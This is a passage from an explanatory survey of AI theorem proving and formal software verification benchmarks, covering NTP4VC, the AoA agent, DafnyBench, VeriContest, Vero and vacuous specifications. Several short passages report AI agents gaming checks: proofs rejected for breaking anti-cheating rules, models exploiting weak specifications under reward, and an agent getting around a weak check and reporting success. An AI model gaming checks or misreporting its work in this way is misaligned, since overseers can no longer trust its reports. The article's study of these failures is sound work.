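| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 0.50% / 2.17% | – | – |
| K2-Think | 0% / 0% | 0.67% / 0.67% | 0% / 0% |
| o4-mini, high effort, one attempt only | 0.50% | 0% | 1.17% |

Sledgehammer proved more conditions in one run than any model did in eight attempts. The best-scoring model was trained to write Minilang, a proof language for Isabelle in which a model plans the proof and leaves small steps to provers. Even with Sledgehammer available, that model proved fewer conditions than Sledgehammer did alone. Two of the models do very well on mathematics. One of them, Goedel-Prover-V2, solves 88.1% of miniF2F, a collection of mostly competition problems, within 32 attempts.

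The hammers solved 27.3% of the C code goals and 10.7% of the Pearl half, while the models solved 5% to 6% of each. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned provers to the kind of condition that industrial code produces.

### Why 18% understates the provers

The team selected the 600 conditions so that existing provers would solve only 20% to 25% of them, leaving room for progress. They ran Why3's strongest tactic, which combines Z3, CVC4, SPASS, Alt-Ergo and E, for ten minutes on a 12-core workstation, and called a condition hard if the tactic failed to prove it. From the chosen projects they took all of the roughly 1,200 hard conditions and only about 350 easy ones. Experts then picked the final 600, of which the tactic solves 132, or 22%.

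Without this selection, the same tactic solved about 62% of the conditions from Why3's bundled examples after the team erased the hints. Sledgehammer runs several of the same provers as the tactic, so the team discarded many conditions that Sledgehammer would probably have solved. A hammer's 18% therefore doesn't show how much of a real project it could prove, and a random sample might well have given the hammers a bigger lead over the models.

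The hammers also look weak beside Why3 on the Pearl half. According to the category scores, the Why3 tactic solved 59 of the 300 Pearl conditions, while the two hammers together solved 32. On the C half, the hammers solved slightly more, 82 against the tactic's 73. The conditions mean the same in every language, so some of the difference on the Pearl half may come from translating them into a proof assistant and then from there to the provers.

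Xu and colleagues also warn that a bug in one of the translation programs could have made some conditions unprovable. They checked for this during selection but couldn't rule it out.

### Typical errors

Many of the models' failures had little to do with deduction. More than 24% of the Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors. In a proof about balanced trees, DeepSeek-V3.1 left out one closing parenthesis and added two that didn't belong. Verification conditions are long, deeply nested, program-generated formulas, so a model that copies one into its proof has many chances to make this kind of mistake.

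At least 9% of the Isabelle attempts failed because they used names that don't exist. In Rocq, o4-mini often gave only the command "why3" as its proof, but Rocq has no such tactic. More than 64% of Goedel-Prover-V2's Lean proofs degenerated into meaningless repetition, such as renaming hypothesis h0 to h16, then h1 to h17, and so on.

A proof assistant detects most of these errors immediately. Unlike a proof agent, the models in this test never received the error messages, so the test measures how well they write a long proof without that feedback.

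### An agent that edits the proof as a tree

By July 2026 the results on the Pearl half had changed greatly. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent AoA proved 89.2% of it with GPT-5.5. Qiyuan Xu is the first author of both this paper and the NTP4VC paper and led the design of Minilang, so the agent's developers knew the benchmark well.

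An abstract syntax tree is the structure of a program or proof without its punctuation. AoA has the model describe each Minilang step in JSON, a common data format that models already use to call software tools. Isabelle carries out the step, and AoA adds the goals that remain to the tree. The paper's example is a proof that inserting x into a binary search tree t adds x to the set of stored elements and changes nothing else:

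1. The model calls for induction on t. Isabelle responds with two goals, one for an empty tree and one for a tree with a value v at the root and subtrees l and r.
2. For the empty tree, the model writes only "Obvious", which sends the goal to the provers.
3. For the other goal, it splits the proof into x < v, x = v and x > v.
4. When x < v, it states that inserting x into the whole tree amounts to inserting x into l and leaving v and r alone. The provers prove this statement, which is the only extra fact the case needs.

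The model chose the induction, the three cases and the extra fact, and the provers proved the remaining steps. A statement like the one in step 4 serves the same purpose as the assertions that the NTP4VC team had erased, so AoA is largely restoring the missing hints. The same family of provers that failed on the whole goal can then prove the pieces.

The tree also makes errors take less work to fix. Conventional agents edit a text file, and the proof assistant reports errors by line number. Each edit shifts the lines below it, so the model has to keep rereading the file and checking what remains to be proved. In AoA, every step has an address in a fixed format, such as 1.2.1 for the first step of the second goal that step 1 created. After an edit, AoA reruns only that step and the later steps in the same block. It then shows the model what changed and hides finished branches.

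### The same model in a different agent

Xu and colleagues compared AoA with Amazon's Isabelle Agent, a conventional agent that edits proof text. Both agents used the same version of Isabelle, could call Sledgehammer, and had 16 processor cores and three hours per goal. Because Amazon's agent was expensive to run, the full comparison covers 50 randomly chosen Pearl goals.

| Agent and model | Goals attempted | Proved | Average cost per proved goal |
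|---|---|---|---|
| AoA, GPT-5.5 | All Pearl goals | 89.2% | $3.90 |
| AoA, GPT-5.5 | 50 | 92.0% | $4.20 |
| Amazon's agent, GPT-5.5 | 50 | 38.0% | $12.70 |
| AoA, Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 92.0% | $10.60 |
| AoA, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 of the 50 | 93.6% | $13.90 |
| Amazon's agent, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 of the 50 | 48.4% | $32.00 |

With GPT-5.5, AoA proved 46 of the 50 goals, including all 19 that Amazon's agent proved. Chance in the choice of goals is very unlikely to explain this 27-goal lead. The choice of model doesn't explain it either, since Amazon's agent is optimized for Claude and trailed by about as much with Claude Opus 4.8. The team stopped the Claude run after 31 goals because it had already cost more than $1,500.

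The costs in the table exaggerate AoA's advantage, partly because a smaller share of the input to Amazon's agent qualified for the discount on input the model had already processed. On the goals that both agents proved with GPT-5.5, AoA cost $2.20 on average, and Amazon's agent would have cost $6.60 if the same share of its input had been discounted. AoA also took about half as long (16.5 minutes against 32.1). Reading proof text and checking open goals accounted for 63% of the input to Amazon's agent, compared with 34% for AoA.

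The verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C, involves roughly 70,000 proof goals, which would cost about $270,000 at $3.90 per goal. Many of those goals are surely easier than the Pearl ones, and a hammer can prove the easiest for almost nothing before an agent starts.

### Do the two papers count the same Pearl goals?

AoA's 89.2% success rate on the Pearl half of NTP4VC probably wasn't measured on exactly the 300 conditions that the NTP4VC paper puts there. No whole number of proofs out of 300 gives 89.2%. The AoA paper also describes its 50 sampled goals as about 18% of the Pearl set, but 50 out of 300 would be about 17%. A set of 277 to 279 goals fits both figures, and AoA would then have proved about 248 of them.

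The team may have dropped about 22 goals that turned out to be unprovable, but this is a guess. Either way, the difference is too small to matter much. If AoA had failed on every missing goal, it would have scored about 83% on all 300. If all 32 of the hammers' successes were among the remaining goals, their score would rise only from 10.7% to about 11.5%.

Some of the Isabelle scores in the NTP4VC results also don't fit a total of 600 conditions. Minilang's 11.46% would be 68.8 conditions, and DeepSeek-V3.1's 6.25% would be 37.5. These and the other Isabelle scores for eight attempts fit a total of 672. The rates are far below Sledgehammer's whichever total is right, but differences of a few tenths of a point aren't meaningful.

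### What changed between 11% and 89%

It's tempting to put the whole improvement down to better models, but at least four things changed between the two tests.

| | NTP4VC test | AoA test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Loop | Up to eight separate attempts, without error messages | Isabelle's response after every edit |
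| Interface | A whole proof as text | Edits to a tree, with small goals passed to provers |
| Budget | 32,000 tokens per attempt and ten minutes for checking | Three hours; 2.4 million tokens per proved goal with GPT-5.5 |

Minilang's own model and AoA used the same proof language, and both could call provers. Minilang's model proved 11.46% of the whole benchmark in eight attempts, so the language and the provers can't account for AoA's result on their own. AoA also needed a stronger model, the loop or the larger budget, and perhaps all three.

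A recent model in a loop with Sledgehammer proved 38% of the sampled goals, well above the hammers' 10.7% and the 19.7% that Why3's tactic achieved on the full Pearl half. The comparison with Amazon's agent holds the model, the time limit and the proof assistant constant, so the rise from 38% to 92% came from the different agent. Xu and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effects of Minilang and tree editing, because each was designed to work with the other. Isabelle's ordinary proof language would be awkward to fit into such a tree, and a text-editing agent for Minilang would be at a disadvantage because models have been trained on so little Minilang text.

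The budgets are closer than the table suggests. Most of the 2.4 million tokens are input, since the model receives the whole conversation again with every tool call. On the goals that both agents proved with GPT-5.5, which were the easier ones, AoA wrote only about 18,000 tokens on average, fewer than NTP4VC allowed for a single attempt.

These figures don't measure how GPT-5.5 would do in a single attempt without feedback. Running it under the original NTP4VC conditions would show how much of the improvement came from the model alone. Running AoA with the provers turned off would also help, since the language model and provers reached 89.2% together.

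Prior exposure to Minilang seems to matter little. The collection of about 340,000 Minilang proofs became public on 22 December 2025, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may have trained on it. But AoA still proved 98.6% of 73 miniF2F problems when it used Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a month before the collection. These are mathematics problems, though, and the team didn't repeat the check on verification conditions.

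### Models and CoqHammer in Rocq

A hammer's success rate depends heavily on the goals. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports a success rate for CoqHammer of roughly 40% on Rocq's standard library and 5.67% on NTP4VC. Goals in Iris, a framework for verifying concurrent programs, go well beyond first-order logic, and the paper calls CoqHammer a poor fit for them.

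According to *Planning to Hammer* (2026), CoqHammer works well on equations, sets and combinations of known facts, but poorly on induction, deep case analysis and long chains of steps. It can often prove the subgoals once something else has broken the goal down. An earlier study by Lu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in GPT-3.5, which often started induction at the right point but couldn't prove the resulting goals. It failed on 520 of 579 theorems from Verdi, a Rocq project for verifying distributed systems.

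In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants*, Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) tested five newer models on the same 579 theorems and on 187 theorems about basic Haskell functions from the hs-to-coq project. Each model had one attempt per theorem and no feedback. "Full context" means the prompt contained the earlier part of the file and the definitions and lemmas from other files that the original proof used.

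| Model | hs-to-coq, full context | hs-to-coq, neither | Verdi, full context | Verdi, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 51.9% | 27.8% | 29.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek Prover V2 | 45.5% | 31.0% | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.9% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5% | 16.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% |

Context made more difference than the choice among the four stronger models. On Verdi, it roughly quadrupled their scores. Some of this help was unrealistic, because in normal use nobody knows in advance which lemmas the finished proof will need, and a hammer has to select them itself. The models may also have memorized some answers, since both projects are public and some of the longer proofs they generated for Verdi matched the originals exactly.

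Bayazıt and colleagues report CoqHammer's result on only three theorems, all of which they had picked because a model's proof was interesting:

- The first says that a trivial one-element data type obeys certain algebraic laws. Two models found a one-line proof, and CoqHammer also solved it.
- The second, from Verdi, has an original proof of 29 tactics. The preceding theorem in the file is its contrapositive, meaning that it says the same thing in the form "if not B, then not A". With that theorem available, o4-mini needed only four basic tactics, and CoqHammer found the same shortcut.
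- The third says that if equality tests for two types are correct, so is the test for pairs of them. DeepSeek R1 gave a short proof by case analysis on a lemma that relates the test to true equality. CoqHammer failed.

The sample leaves out any theorem that CoqHammer could prove and the models could not, so two out of three is not a success rate and doesn't show which is stronger. The third theorem does fit CoqHammer's known weakness with case analysis. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and were run without a loop, so their scores are probably well below what current proof agents could reach on the same files.

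*A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes CoqHammer as the leading general-purpose symbolic prover for Rocq and extends it with tactics that a language model extracted from existing proofs.

### Research mathematics

In research mathematics, language models have gone far beyond what any classical prover has done. One example is VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it on 23 November 2026, both with versions for Lean. The problem concerns two quantities that look almost alike, the determinant and the permanent. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums with one term for every way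 of choosing one entry from each row and column, so a 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms.

Gaussian elimination computes the determinant of a table of that size in a few thousand operations. The two proofs establish that the permanent has no comparably fast method over ordinary numbers, where the work of computing it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. In his November post *VP ≠ VNP*, Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

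Classical provers have settled open questions too. In 1996, EQP, an ancestor of today's Prover9, solved the Robbins problem in algebra. The problem was whether a few short equations imply another, as in Tao's project, and a prover can work on such a question by deriving one equation after another. VP ≠ VNP, by contrast, concerns all possible ways of computing the permanent, for tables of every size. A proof almost certainly needs definitions and lemmas that don't appear in the statement, and provers are poor at inventing them. The same difficulty arises on a small scale with the pigeonhole principle, where a well-chosen abbreviation makes a short proof possible.

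Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes one way for an AI system to supply such lemmas. A language model writes an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas that should each have a very short proof. It then translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects any errors Lean reports. A search guided by a second model tries tactics on each lemma. If a tactic leaves several goals, all must be proved, so the search works on the hardest first. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, which exposes false lemmas early. If the main theorem remains unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved, writes new ones and starts again.

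Like AoA, Aristotle uses a language model to break a theorem into smaller goals. AoA gives those goals to classical provers, whereas Aristotle uses a neural network to choose the tactics, except in geometry, for which it has a separate symbolic solver. Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with this approach.

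## Software tasks judged by a verifier

The proof goals in NTP4VC came from programs that people had written and specified. Other tests leave more of that work to the language model, and a verifier such as Dafny, Verus or Lean accepts or rejects the finished file. In the easiest version of the index loop, the model would receive the loop and its specification and supply only the invariant i ≤ n. In a harder version, it would receive only the specification (n ≥ 0 at the start, i = n at the end) and write the loop and the invariant. In the hardest, it would receive a sentence such as "count up to n" and write the specification as well.

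The verifier's result is weaker evidence of success when the model writes more of what is being checked. The result is enough to establish whether the model succeeded if people fixed the specification in advance, but if the model wrote the specification, someone still has to check that it expresses the task.

### Hints for finished programs

*DafnyBench* (2025) contains more than 750 verified Dafny programs, about 53,000 lines of code, with their assertions and invariants removed. A model has to write enough new ones for Dafny to accept each program. In June 2024 the best result was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues reran the test for *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and got 89.2% with Claude Opus 4.1. They tested seven models, and 96.8% of the programs were solved by at least one of them, although some models attempted only part of the collection.

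*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 92.7%, which appears to be the highest so far for a single model. Its agent ran Gemini 3.1 Pro for up to 20 rounds and returned Dafny's error messages after each one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% in a single attempt, about the same as Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024 with error messages. The paper reports a 6.5-point lead over earlier systems, but its comparison omits Claude Opus 4.1's result, which would cut the lead to 3.5 points. Memorization may have helped all the recent models, because many of the programs came from public GitHub repositories.

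VeriContest includes a similar task in Rust. The model receives a competition problem's Verus specification and a working solution, and has to add the proof. When Xie and colleagues published the benchmark in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced an accepted proof for about 14% of the problems in a single attempt. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 agents had proved all 1,007 solutions correct, using Lean instead of Verus.

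The agents worked inside Rust-Prover, a tool that Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Rust-Prover translates the code and specification into Lean, turns each specification into one or more theorems, and runs a fixed sequence of tactics. An agent then tries to prove whatever the tactics leave unproved. The agent may submit a proof up to 40 times in three hours and run Lean freely in between. The whole run produced 1,325 proofs in about 35 hours for $1,792.

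One problem is to reverse the digits of an integer. The program repeatedly moves the last digit of a number, cur, to the end of a result, res. After one pass on 123, cur is 12 and res is 3. Opus 5.5 found the invariant that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current pair always leads to the right answer, here 321. It finished the proof in about two minutes, without having seen the benchmark's own proof, which uses essentially the same invariant.

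The improvement from 14% to 100% reflects both better models and the chance to revise. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. In a separate test on ten of the Lean theorems, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort, while the older Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried with the same budget. Memorization may have raised the Verus scores, since the reference proofs were public before Opus 5.5 came out, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed to memorize.

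### Code and proof together

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. One of their tasks is to add two numbers represented as lists of binary digits, with the least significant digit first, so [0, 1, 1] stands for 6. The specification requires the output to be a valid list that stands for the sum of the inputs. The model has to write the program and prove that it meets the specification.

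Nine models were tested in September 2025 on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages. Each model usually had five attempts per task and received error messages between attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% combine results from several models, and no single model reached them. They are also a poor basis for ranking the languages. Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model has to rule out overflow, whereas Dafny's integers are unbounded. The team also used language models to translate many of the specifications, and some translations changed the task. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) avoids this problem by giving 77 classical algorithms identical requirements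 in all three languages.

The low Lean score depended heavily on the procedure. Someone proving a theorem in Lean normally sees the remaining goals after every step, but these models saw them only five times per task. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) repeated the original procedure on 423 of the Lean tasks and found that, without extended reasoning, newer closed models from US companies did about as well as older ones. With up to 50 calls and a search tool for Lean's mathematics library, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0%.

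WybeCoder combines the Dafny and Lean approaches. A model writes an ordinary program with loops and invariants, the SMT solver cvc5 proves as many of the verification conditions as it can, and the model proves the rest in Lean. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, give the example of a program that adds the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. GPT-5 supplied an invariant for the running total after i passes:

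15 × total = i(2i − 1)(2i + 1)(12i² − 7)

For i = 2, the total is 1 + 81 = 82, and both sides equal 1,230. The automatic stage proved that the loop preserves this equation. It couldn't prove that the formula equals the specification's formula, which is arranged differently, so GPT-5 wrote an 82-line Lean proof that they are equal. In a purely SMT-based tool, the model would have had to guess which extra assertions might help the solver.

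On Verina, a set of 189 small programming tasks, this approach solved 55% with 32 rounds of revision, compared with 15% to 18% for earlier methods on similarly small budgets. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 74.1% with 16 separate agents running for up to 32 rounds each. The best result on a second benchmark was 62%. The gain can't all be attributed to the solver, because the earlier results came from other models, which were asked for programs in a different style. The solve rates also include proofs that a task's specification can't be satisfied.

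Some Verina specifications already contain a solution. One asks for the number of list elements below a threshold and states this requirement with an expression that computes the number. A model can copy the expression into its program, which makes the proof trivial. Gloeckle and colleagues require programs to compute the result with loops and basic operations, and they use a language model to enforce this rule. They warn that Harmonic's 96.8% score on Verina is hard to interpret without such a control.

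### From ordinary language to a verified program

The VerifyThis competition gives human teams 90 minutes to specify, write and verify an algorithm. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) turned its challenges from 2011 to 2024 into 154 tasks, which nine models attempted with seven verification tools. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.62% of the tasks on its first attempt and 9.37% after four rounds of error messages. In an easier version that supplied part of the solution, a DeepSeek model scored highest, at 16.01%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

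The pass rates may also be too high, because a task counted as passed if the verifier reported no errors, and the verifier had no independent specification to compare with the model's. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether its own specification matched the task, but reported the answers separately from the pass rates.

VeriContest tests model-written specifications against examples of right and wrong outputs. In the version of the results that Serbanuta and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 succeeded in a single attempt on 92.18% of the coding tasks, 48.31% of the specification tasks, 13.95% of the proof tasks and 5.29% of the tasks that combine all three. If the three skills were independent, the combined rate would be about 6%. With a proof rate of 100%, which the Lean agents achieved, it would be about 45%. This rough calculation suggests that specifications are now the main obstacle.

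In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (November 2026) built a system called VCG on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than the one in the Lean run. VCG reached only 7.79% on the combined task for VeriContest's LeetCode problems, where GPT-5.5 had scored 5.51%.

### Cryptography, operating systems and whole repositories

Verifying real systems takes thousands of lemmas, far more than the few needed for short competition programs. Amazon's s2n-bignum library performs arithmetic on very large numbers for cryptography. Experts wrote it in assembly language and verified it in HOL Light, a proof assistant. In *s2n-bignum-bench*, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,284 theorems from those proofs. The easiest are facts about machine words, such as "p or not q" being the same as "not (not p and q)" bit by bit. The hardest are claims that a whole routine, run instruction by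 instruction from a suitable initial state of registers and memory, leaves the right number in the right place.

In March 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex proved 4.4% of the theorems at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort. It had one attempt at each theorem and couldn't run HOL Light or search for lemmas. The prompt contained the statement and one worked example, but no definitions from the library. A person would struggle to write these proofs under the same conditions, so the result is a poor guide to how well a current proof agent would do.

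The seL4 kernel's original verification took about 20 person-years and produced more than 100,000 lines of proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses small language models trained on steps from existing proofs. A model suggests the next step, Isabelle carries it out, and other tools discard any resulting goal that has a counterexample. If the search stalls, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof. The system proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 test theorems, whereas an earlier attempt with fine-tuned models had proved 88 of 1,077 (about 8%).

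General coding agents also do well on theorems from existing projects. According to *SeVerus* (2026), the best agent in an earlier study solved over 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight Verus systems. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks sampled from VeriSoftBench, a collection of 500 tasks from Lean projects. Results still depend on the software used to run the model. With added Lean tools, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 100 tasks through one coding program and at most 70 through another.

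These tasks usually come with supporting lemmas that people have already written. *SeVerus* removes the supporting proofs step by step to test how models perform without them. All three models it compares succeeded less often and cost more as the support decreased.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 real code repositories, which were turned into Lean projects with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. In its bank-ledger example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. Agents either prove that supplied code meets every specification or write both the code and the proofs, and they must build any support the proofs need. They have 90 minutes per repository and can run Lean throughout.

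| Agent's model | Repositories completed, code and proof | Repositories completed, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high effort | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra-high effort | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote the code, but completed only 63% of the repositories. The specifications it missed tended to depend on the same few invariants that it had not found. Across the agents and both modes, 82 runs completed a repository. Helper lemmas typically made up just over 70% of the proof text in these runs, and in 80 of them at least one lemma helped prove two or more specifications. Time was a bigger limit for the Claude models, which did not attempt a proof for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved.

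An agent that writes the code as well as the proofs has some freedom to make the proofs easier. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code.

Developers have also begun to run whole verification projects with agents. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes one such project on xv6, a small operating-system kernel. Many Claude Code agents work in parallel and share notes about designs and failed approaches. By September 2026 they had produced 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The developers don't need to read most of the proofs, because Rocq checks them, but checking has become slow enough to delay further work.

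### What acceptance proves

When a sound verifier accepts a program, the program meets its specification on every input the specification allows, as long as the model can't switch off a check or change the theorem. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore compare every theorem statement byte for byte with the original and have Lean list the axioms behind each proof. Such precautions are necessary. Vero's grader rejected the attempted proofs for 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished at extra-high effort, because those proofs broke the anti-cheating rules.

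A verifier checks a program only against the properties in its specification. Breen and colleagues asked AxDafny to write and verify programs for 250 competition problems, and Dafny accepted 56.4%. They then compiled the accepted programs to Python and ran the competition's tests. Of 75 accepted programs for easy problems, 32 passed and 43 ran out of time or memory. Of 52 for medium problems, only 6 passed. None of the failing programs gave a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, and the conversion to Python slowed the programs further.

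Sometimes the verifier checks a translation of the program instead of the program itself. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports a system that proved 72 of 103 correct programs by modelling them in Dafny, but also "proved" 5 programs labelled incorrect. Serbanuta and colleagues tested their own translation from Rust to Lean on 19,555 inputs and found no difference in output.

A weak specification causes a more basic problem. Suppose a function sorts a list a and returns a list b, and the specification requires only that b is in order:

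for all positions i < j in b, b[i] ≤ b[j]

A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this requirement. The proof is valid but vacuous, because an empty list has no pair of elements that could be out of order. The table adds requirements one at a time to show how much a useful specification has to contain. Each row keeps the requirements above it, and the outputs are for the input [3, 1, 1].

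| Requirement added | An output that satisfies the specification |
|---|---|
| b is in order | [] |
| b is as long as a | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every value in b occurs in a | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every value in a occurs in b | [1, 3, 3] |
| Each value occurs equally often in a and b | [1, 1, 3] only |

A contradictory assumption has an even stronger effect. If a specification assumes that n is both positive and negative, no input qualifies, so the verifier will accept any claim about the result.

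Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Tan (2026) found in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that models can learn to exploit such flaws when they are rewarded in training for passing Dafny's checks.

### Accepted programs with almost nothing to prove

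In a November 2026 study, Vempaty and colleagues counted how many accepted programs had a meaningful requirement to meet. They reproduced a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, in which a model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three collections of coding tasks.

| Collection | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a definition from the specification file |
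|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what the result must satisfy. Dafny still checked that these programs terminate and avoid errors such as reading past the end of an array, but not that they return the right answer. The example in the method's prompt has no postcondition either. It lists expected outputs, which Dafny assumes are correct during verification and tests only when the program runs.

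The last column slightly overstates the problem, because a postcondition such as "result = 2 × x" can be complete without using a separate definition. The figures also describe one method whose prompt never asked for postconditions, so they don't apply to benchmarks such as DafnyBench, where people set the requirements beforehand.

Vempaty and colleagues propose an automatic check that rejects a program unless at least one postcondition uses a definition from the specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, but it doesn't test whether the definition is adequate. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the definition counts any non-negative number as correct. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore passes both Dafny and the new check. VCG enforces this check on all its output, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on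 one Rust benchmark and 14.8% on VeriContest's LeetCode problems failed hidden tests.

The second defence they recommend is Post2Exe, a check from VeriContest that turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. A postcondition that accepts 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7] fails this check. Serbanuta and colleagues used a similar test on their restated specifications, but could complete it for only 658 of 1,007, partly because some contain "for all" statements that a program can't check case by case. An AI agent compared 209 of the other 349 with the originals and found none wrong or weakened.

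Other teams use the verifier to find bad specifications. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated models of distributed systems into Verus and discarded any task that Verus accepted with an empty proof. Of the 13,608 language-model translations judged provable, 1,235 turned out to be trivial or vacuous. Vero lets agents submit a proof that a specification cannot be satisfied, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. In the xv6 project, the specifications of individual functions must fit together to prove one theorem about the whole kernel, so Rocq rejects the final proof if a faulty specification creates a conflict between parts of the kernel.

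None of these methods can guarantee that a specification includes everything people wanted. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a verifiable form of the Ada language. One encoder for post-quantum cryptography worked for only one set of parameters, and a key-derivation routine put data in transposed order, yet both passed every proof obligation. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success. The developers rely on test vectors, tests against other implementations and human review of the specifications to catch such errors.

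## What a gap in genuine deduction would mean

Once Lean or Dafny accepts a language model's proof, the proof is valid however the model found it. Some researchers still want to know whether the model deduced anything. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* attributes low scores on VCoT-Bench to reliance on "syntactic scaffolding rather than principled deduction". McGinness and Baumgartner describe models as imitating logical reasoning, although o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the best prompt, answered every question correctly and wrote out every necessary step. If a perfect score with complete steps can still count as imitation, "genuine deduction" must mean more than getting the logic right.

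### Three claims behind one phrase

"Models don't genuinely deduce" can mean that their conclusions are unreliable, that their written steps don't account for their answers, or that they match familiar patterns instead of following a general rule. Different evidence bears on each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable conclusions | Wrong answers on problems with known answers | High accuracy on new problems of the relevant kind and length |
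| Steps that don't account for the answer | A checker rejects the steps, or the answer survives a change to a step it should depend on | Valid steps, and answers that change when the steps do |
| No general rule | Errors that fit a particular shortcut when the wording changes but the logic doesn't | Steady accuracy on new wordings and longer problems, or traces of the rule inside the network |

Being reliable is different from having a general rule. A lookup table of every sum up to 999 + 999 is perfectly reliable within its range but contains no general rule for addition. A child who has learned to carry digits knows the rule but may still get long sums wrong.

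The claim about written steps also conflates justifying an answer with showing how the network reached it. Steps justify an answer if the answer follows from them, and a prover can test this, as Vampire did for DeepSeek R1's chains of thought. No proof checker can test whether the steps reflect how the network reached its answer. A mathematician might guess a theorem from a picture and then write a correct proof that doesn't mention the picture. The complete steps that McGinness and Baumgartner found are good evidence of justification but provide little evidence about causes or general rules, so they neither support nor refute the word "imitate".

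### The argument from sensitivity

The usual case against models runs roughly as follows:

1. A true deducer's success depends on logical form, and not on wording, familiarity or nearby context.
2. Language models' success depends on wording, familiarity and nearby context.
3. So language models don't truly deduce.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and plenty of evidence supports the second premise. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse on logic problems about mathematics than on identically structured ones about university life, and distractors lowered most models' scores. The first premise is much harder to defend.

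One objection uses the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in the 1960s. Competence is what someone knows how to do, and performance is what they manage on a given occasion, with limited memory and attention. A person who understands multiplication may still fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. Similarly, a model might have the right rule but lose track of it in a long problem. This objection can excuse any failure unless it comes with a prediction. If the problem is performance, the model should make fewer errors when tasks are shorter, use simpler notation or require less memory.

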